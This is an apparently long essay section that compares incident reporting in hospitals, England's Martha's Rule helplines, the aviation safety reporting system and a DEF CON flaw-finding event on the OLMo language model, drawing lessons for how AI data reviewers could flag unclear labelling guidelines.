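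Staff filed 79 percent of the reports on the one-page form and most of the rest by phone. Phone reports took more than nine minutes on average and were more likely to concern someone's behavior or performance (7.2 percent, against 2.3 percent of forms). Perhaps people tell a nurse on the phone things they wouldn't write down, or perhaps people with something awkward to report chose to phone. Either way, a client that gives reviewers only a quick button might hear little about some kinds of trouble, such as a team lead who gives out wrong answers.

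The results cannot show which part of the package was effective. Doctors in the three units that held at least three feedback sessions for them filed more reports than doctors in the other seven units combined. But the sessions weren't assigned at random, and doctors who care about safety are also more likely to attend a meeting about it, so the sessions may not explain the extra reports. General practitioners at the regional hospitals didn't attend the training in how to investigate incidents, although they were offered compensation for lost wages.

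Such a trial would be much easier to run in AI review. Evans and colleagues calculated that they needed 10,375 bed days in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 100 to 150 reports per 10,000 bed days. By the same arithmetic, a client whose reviewers flag 1 percent of items would need 10,375 items in each group to detect a rise to 1.5 percent. The largest projects in the Indian annotation centres produced that many labels in a few hours. A real trial would need many more, because people in the same team behave alike, and it should run for months so that the novelty wears off. But a vendor with tens of teams could give the new button to half of them at random, and hardly any hospital has managed that kind of random assignment.

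### Two emergency departments

In 2009 an emergency-medicine programme in Texas gave its doctors their own online reporting tool, separate from the hospital-wide system they had mostly ignored. Reports at its two sites rose from 81 in the first year to 561 in 2012, or from 0.07 to 0.44 percent of visits (Okafor, Doshi and colleagues, 2015, *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*).

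The form fitted on one page, with a short list of incident types in ordinary clinical language and a box for describing what happened. Only a small committee, mostly emergency physicians, could see who had written a report. The colleagues involved got an email at once, could read the report without seeing the author's name, and added their own account. Anyone who filed a report could later look up the committee's conclusions.

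There was no comparison group, and the 81 reports came from a year that started in March. The figures cover residents and other clinicians as well as senior doctors. The 2012 total also includes types of report that weren't available in 2009. From August 2010 people could report an "interesting case" or praise a trainee, which was meant to make the tool feel less like an accusation, and later versions added types such as triage and documentation. The new types don't explain most of the growth, since the most common reports every year were about delays and the management of patients.

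A better sign is that the share of senior doctors who filed a report rose from one in three in 2009 to three in four in 2012, so the increase in reports didn't come from a few enthusiasts.

The committee's workload grew from about eight reports a month in the first year to 47 a month by 2012. Each report also triggered emails to every clinician involved, with a reminder if they hadn't replied within three days. The extra work gave the committee several accounts of the same event while people still remembered it. Under the old system, it had searched patient records for warning signs, such as a patient returning within 72 hours, and had often asked staff for their memories a month or more later. Okafor and colleagues think they understood errors better with the new system, but they couldn't tell whether patients had become safer. They advise departments to reorganise the reviewing as reports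 increase, so that feedback doesn't slow down.

### A course, a game and a shorter form

Training alone has a weaker record. Jansma, Wagner and colleagues (2011), in *Effects on incident reporting after educating residents in patient safety*, studied a three-month safety course for 44 trainee doctors at a Dutch hospital. All the hospital's trainees together filed 19 incident reports in the eight months before the course and 44 in the eight months after. At a similar hospital without the course, the number fell from 10 to 7 and then to none.

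This is better evidence than most because it includes a comparison hospital, but it covers only two hospitals and very few reports. About 130 trainees worked at the hospital with the course, so even afterwards they each filed, on average, roughly one report every two years. According to their questionnaires, trainees who had reported before the course reported more after it, but the number who reported at all did not rise. Nearly all of the trainees had said beforehand that they seriously intended to report, so the course could do little more to persuade them.

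During the course, the same trainees showed that they could notice incidents. Each got ten pocket cards and a request to fill them in. Thirty-six trainees returned 165 cards in less than three months, compared with a total of 130 reports entered into the hospital's system in eight months. The cards described a needle left in a patient's bed, a suction pump that failed during a delivery, and a patient who fasted all day for an operation that nobody had put on the list. The cards were coursework, which must explain part of the difference, but asking directly also seems to have brought out more reports, as with the developers who checked SWE-bench.

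Jansma and colleagues suggest the official count was also low because trainees may have asked a nurse to file the report. A reviewer who mentions a contradiction to her team lead may also feel that she has reported it. Junior doctors in Ireland seem to have had a similar habit. *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game* tested a game meant to teach them why reporting matters. Reporting changed significantly at one hospital but not at the other, where almost three-quarters of the junior doctors said they had discussed their concerns informally with someone.

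*Implementation of a novel TRIZ-based model* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes how a hospital in Taipei tried to make reporting less work. National rules fixed the contents of the form, so managers couldn't shorten it, but they had the computer fill in the patient's details and vital signs. They also stopped asking staff for a follow-up report on less serious events, held workshops, and paid rewards that grew with the severity of the event. Reports rose from 34 to 50 a month.

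In staff surveys before and after the change, the share who complained that reporting took too long fell from 75 to 29 percent, while the share who worried about blame fell only from 53 to 40 percent. Reporting rose by half even though many staff still feared blame, which fits the view that the effort of reporting matters more than fear of blame for routine reports. However, the study had no comparison group and ran through the pandemic, which could have changed both the number of incidents and the time staff had to report them.

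Lee and colleagues worried about a flood of trivial reports, the problem in Takáts's model of banks that raise too many false alarms, so they paid more for reports of serious events. A client could copy this by giving larger rewards for flags when the unclear rule affects more items. It can usually count those items once it knows what to search for. Dropping the follow-up report saved everybody time on minor events, but staff no longer wrote down what had caused them.

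*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes an American pilot that asked nurses to concentrate on a few kinds of event and describe them more fully, then gave them feedback. The reasoning is that near misses have the same causes as serious accidents and happen far more often, so a hospital doesn't need to hear about all of them, only to get good descriptions of some from people who were there and still remember the details. This applies even more strongly to flags about guidelines. A client gains almost nothing from the 200th flag about the lisinopril conflict, but would gain a lot from one that quotes both rules.

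### An escalation list without phone numbers

Unlike an incident report, which describes something that has already happened, escalation tries to change a decision while there is still time. At a hospital in New Jersey, a cardiologist insisted on giving a patient dofetilide, a heart drug, although a heart tracing showed that it would be dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists forcefully warned him, but the patient got the drug and developed a life-threatening heart rhythm.

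The hospital's investigators concluded that the nurses had lacked a clear way to take the matter to someone above him. They drew up a list of people to call, in order, and trained every nursing unit to use it. A year after the launch, Sur, Besa and colleagues began surveying nursing staff about it (*Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, 2025). Of the 128 whose answers they analysed, 89 had at some point feared that a clinician's actions could harm a patient. More than half of those 89 had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact beyond the clinician and their own supervisor. Staff with many years at the hospital were as likely to have hesitated for this reason as newcomers.

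About a quarter of respondents had already used the new list, and most said they would use it if they had to. But 47 percent weren't sure how to use it, and more than a third had never heard of it. Only about 9 percent of the people invited replied, and they were probably more interested in safety than their colleagues, so awareness across the hospital may have been even lower.

This is partly because the copies displayed at the nurses' stations left out the phone numbers, which only supervisors and managers had. A nurse who wanted to bypass her supervisor might have had to ask a supervisor for the number. Vendors can easily make the same mistake by telling reviewers they may escalate unclear cases and then routing every message through the team lead. Sur and colleagues didn't record how often staff called anyone on the list or what happened when they did, so the study can't show whether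 doctors got useful warnings or just more calls.

### Martha's Rule

England has gone further by letting patients and their families escalate too. Since 2024, under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff who think someone is getting worse have been able to call a helpline and ask for a rapid review by clinicians from outside the team in charge. The rule is named after Martha Mills, a girl who died in hospital, and her parents campaigned for it.

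The helplines took 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026, 72 percent of them through the route for families and carers (NHS England, *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026*, 2026). Calls have become more frequent as more hospitals have joined. The government extended the scheme to all maternity services in June 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 2026). It is due to reach every accident and emergency department by March 2028 (Healthcare Today, *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es*, 2026).

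BMJ Group's *Martha’s rule* gives the fullest account of what the calls led to, for the 16 months to December 2025:

| | Number | For every 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 10,119 | 100 |
| Calls that helped to identify a patient getting worse | 3,457 | 34 |
| Patients whose treatment changed | 1,885 | 19 |
| Patients moved to more intensive care | 446 | 4 |

One call in 23 moved a patient to a higher level of care. A hospital should accept a great many false alarms, because an unnecessary review takes a clinician part of an hour, while a patient can die if staff miss a deterioration. A wrong label does far less harm, so a client that got one useful flag in 23 might well lose patience.

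Some of the other calls were useful too. By February 2026, 2,951 had dealt with clinical concerns such as late medication or tests, and 3,054 had helped with communication or plans for going home, according to Healthcare Management's *Over 12,000 calls to Martha's Rule helplines in first 18 months*. The health service itself judged these calls useful, and an emergency helpline may be an expensive way to sort out a discharge, but the usual process had evidently failed to do so.

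Staff make a small share of the calls to Martha's Rule helplines. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports that they made 1,781 calls in that period, or about 100 a month nationwide. Of these, 61 percent helped to identify a patient who was getting worse, compared with about a third of all calls. Trained people are more selective, but some may also call only when they are nearly certain, which would make the helpline look accurate while less obvious cases go unreported.

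Families are less accurate, but they know things that staff don't, such as how the patient normally looks and talks. Similarly, the woman in the lisinopril example knows her usual dose, which the rater doesn't. A button that let chatbot users report an answer as unsafe or confusing would produce many unhelpful reports, but also some facts that no reviewer could supply.

None of these figures shows how many patients the ward team would have noticed an hour later without a call. Social Care Today's *Over 500 patients received urgent care under Martha’s Rule* (2026) reports 524 transfers by February 2026, but some of those patients would surely have been transferred anyway. Because hospitals joined at different times, researchers could compare early joiners with late ones to see whether deaths or emergencies fell.

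### What pilots get for reporting

People most often cite the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model reporting scheme. It has collected reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976, and it has four features that most hospital and annotation systems don't have together.

- **A neutral receiver.** The Federal Aviation Administration regulates flying and funds the system, but the space agency NASA receives the reports. NASA can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence.
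- **Confidentiality.** NASA knows who sent a report, so its analysts can ring up with questions. They remove identifying details before anyone else sees it.
- **Limited immunity.** If the regulator finds out about a violation some other way, it generally waives the penalty for a person who reported it within ten days. This doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.
- **Published feedback.** NASA warns the people who can correct a hazard, prints selected reports in a monthly newsletter, and keeps a public database.

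Jansma and colleagues write that reporting systems have made aviation and the petrochemical industry measurably safer. Aviation has certainly become safer, but its aircraft, training and navigation also improved over the same decades. The number of reports can't show which of the four features matters most either, because pilots have had all four together from early on.

Immunity probably explains much of why pilots report. A pilot who strays from her assigned altitude has a selfish reason to report it the same week, even if she expects no one to learn from it. Immunity must also affect what she reports, since she has more reason to write up a mistake she could lose her licence over than a confusing chart that caused no violation. In the payoff model of reviewing, a flag protects the reviewer from a penalty, but few vendors promise this. A client could promise it in one sentence, by telling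 reviewers that an error on an item they flagged before the quality check won't lower their score. To stop reviewers from flagging everything, the client could require them to name the rules they're unsure about.

Neutrality would be harder to copy because reviewers usually work under confidentiality terms and couldn't send a guideline to an outside body unless the client agreed. A large client could at least route flags to a small internal team that doesn't score reviewers or choose vendors. That team would also see when reviewers at several vendors had all found the same paragraph of a guideline unclear, which no single vendor could know.

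Reporting schemes have to pay for people who understand the reports. NASA employs experienced aviation staff to read them, whereas the South Australian trial sent most reports to managers who already had full-time jobs. Pilots also have a personal stake in reporting problems because they fly the planes, but a reviewer who keeps quiet about a contradiction in the guidelines will never be hurt by the result.

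### Hackers and a language model's documentation

AI developers have begun to adopt a practice from software security, in which researchers report weaknesses in a product to the company that makes it. In August 2024, the organisers of an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, challenged the audience to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model, and predicted that they would fail. *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) reports that 495 people took part.

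A flaw here could be any way the model failed to perform as people had reason to expect, not just a security hole. The difference between a flaw and an incident is useful for reviewers too. The paper mentions two recorded incidents in which lawyers gave courts briefs citing cases a chatbot had made up. Both incidents came from the same flaw, just as many doubtful labels can come from one contradiction.

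A language model can give almost any answer once, so a single bad answer proves little. Participants therefore had to support each report with an evaluation, meaning a set of prompts and answers that showed a pattern. A panel from OLMo's safety programme judged whether each report justified changing the model's public documentation, and paid cash for those that did. Of the schemes described here, this one comes closest to what a guideline writer needs, because participants compared a system with its written description and good reports led to changes in that description.

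It also shows how much work the receiver can face. For each report, the panel had to check whether the evidence showed a pattern, whether the documentation already covered it, and whether someone else had already reported it. If every participant had sent in just one report and each had taken 15 minutes to judge, the panel would have needed about 124 hours. Three people working full days couldn't have finished that before the conference ended. Slow judging is also a problem at a live event because participants who don't hear back can't improve their next report.

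The exercise had no comparison group, and people who go to a hacking conference enjoy looking for faults, so it can't show how much a bounty would change the behaviour of ordinary reviewers. It does suggest that strangers will work carefully on a model's flaws when they get a clear target, a reply and some money. *To Err is AI* also warns that relations between people who report flaws and the companies that receive the reports could start out hostile.

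Some companies now run permanent bounty schemes. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting for AI, cites those of ODIN and Anthropic. These schemes invite outsiders to attack a model, so they would not cover a contradiction in a client's guidelines. A client could set up an internal version with little effort, because contradictions in a document are much easier to verify than flaws in a model. If a rater sends in the two rule numbers and one conversation to which both apply, the recipient can check the claim in a couple of minutes, without statistics or medical knowledge.
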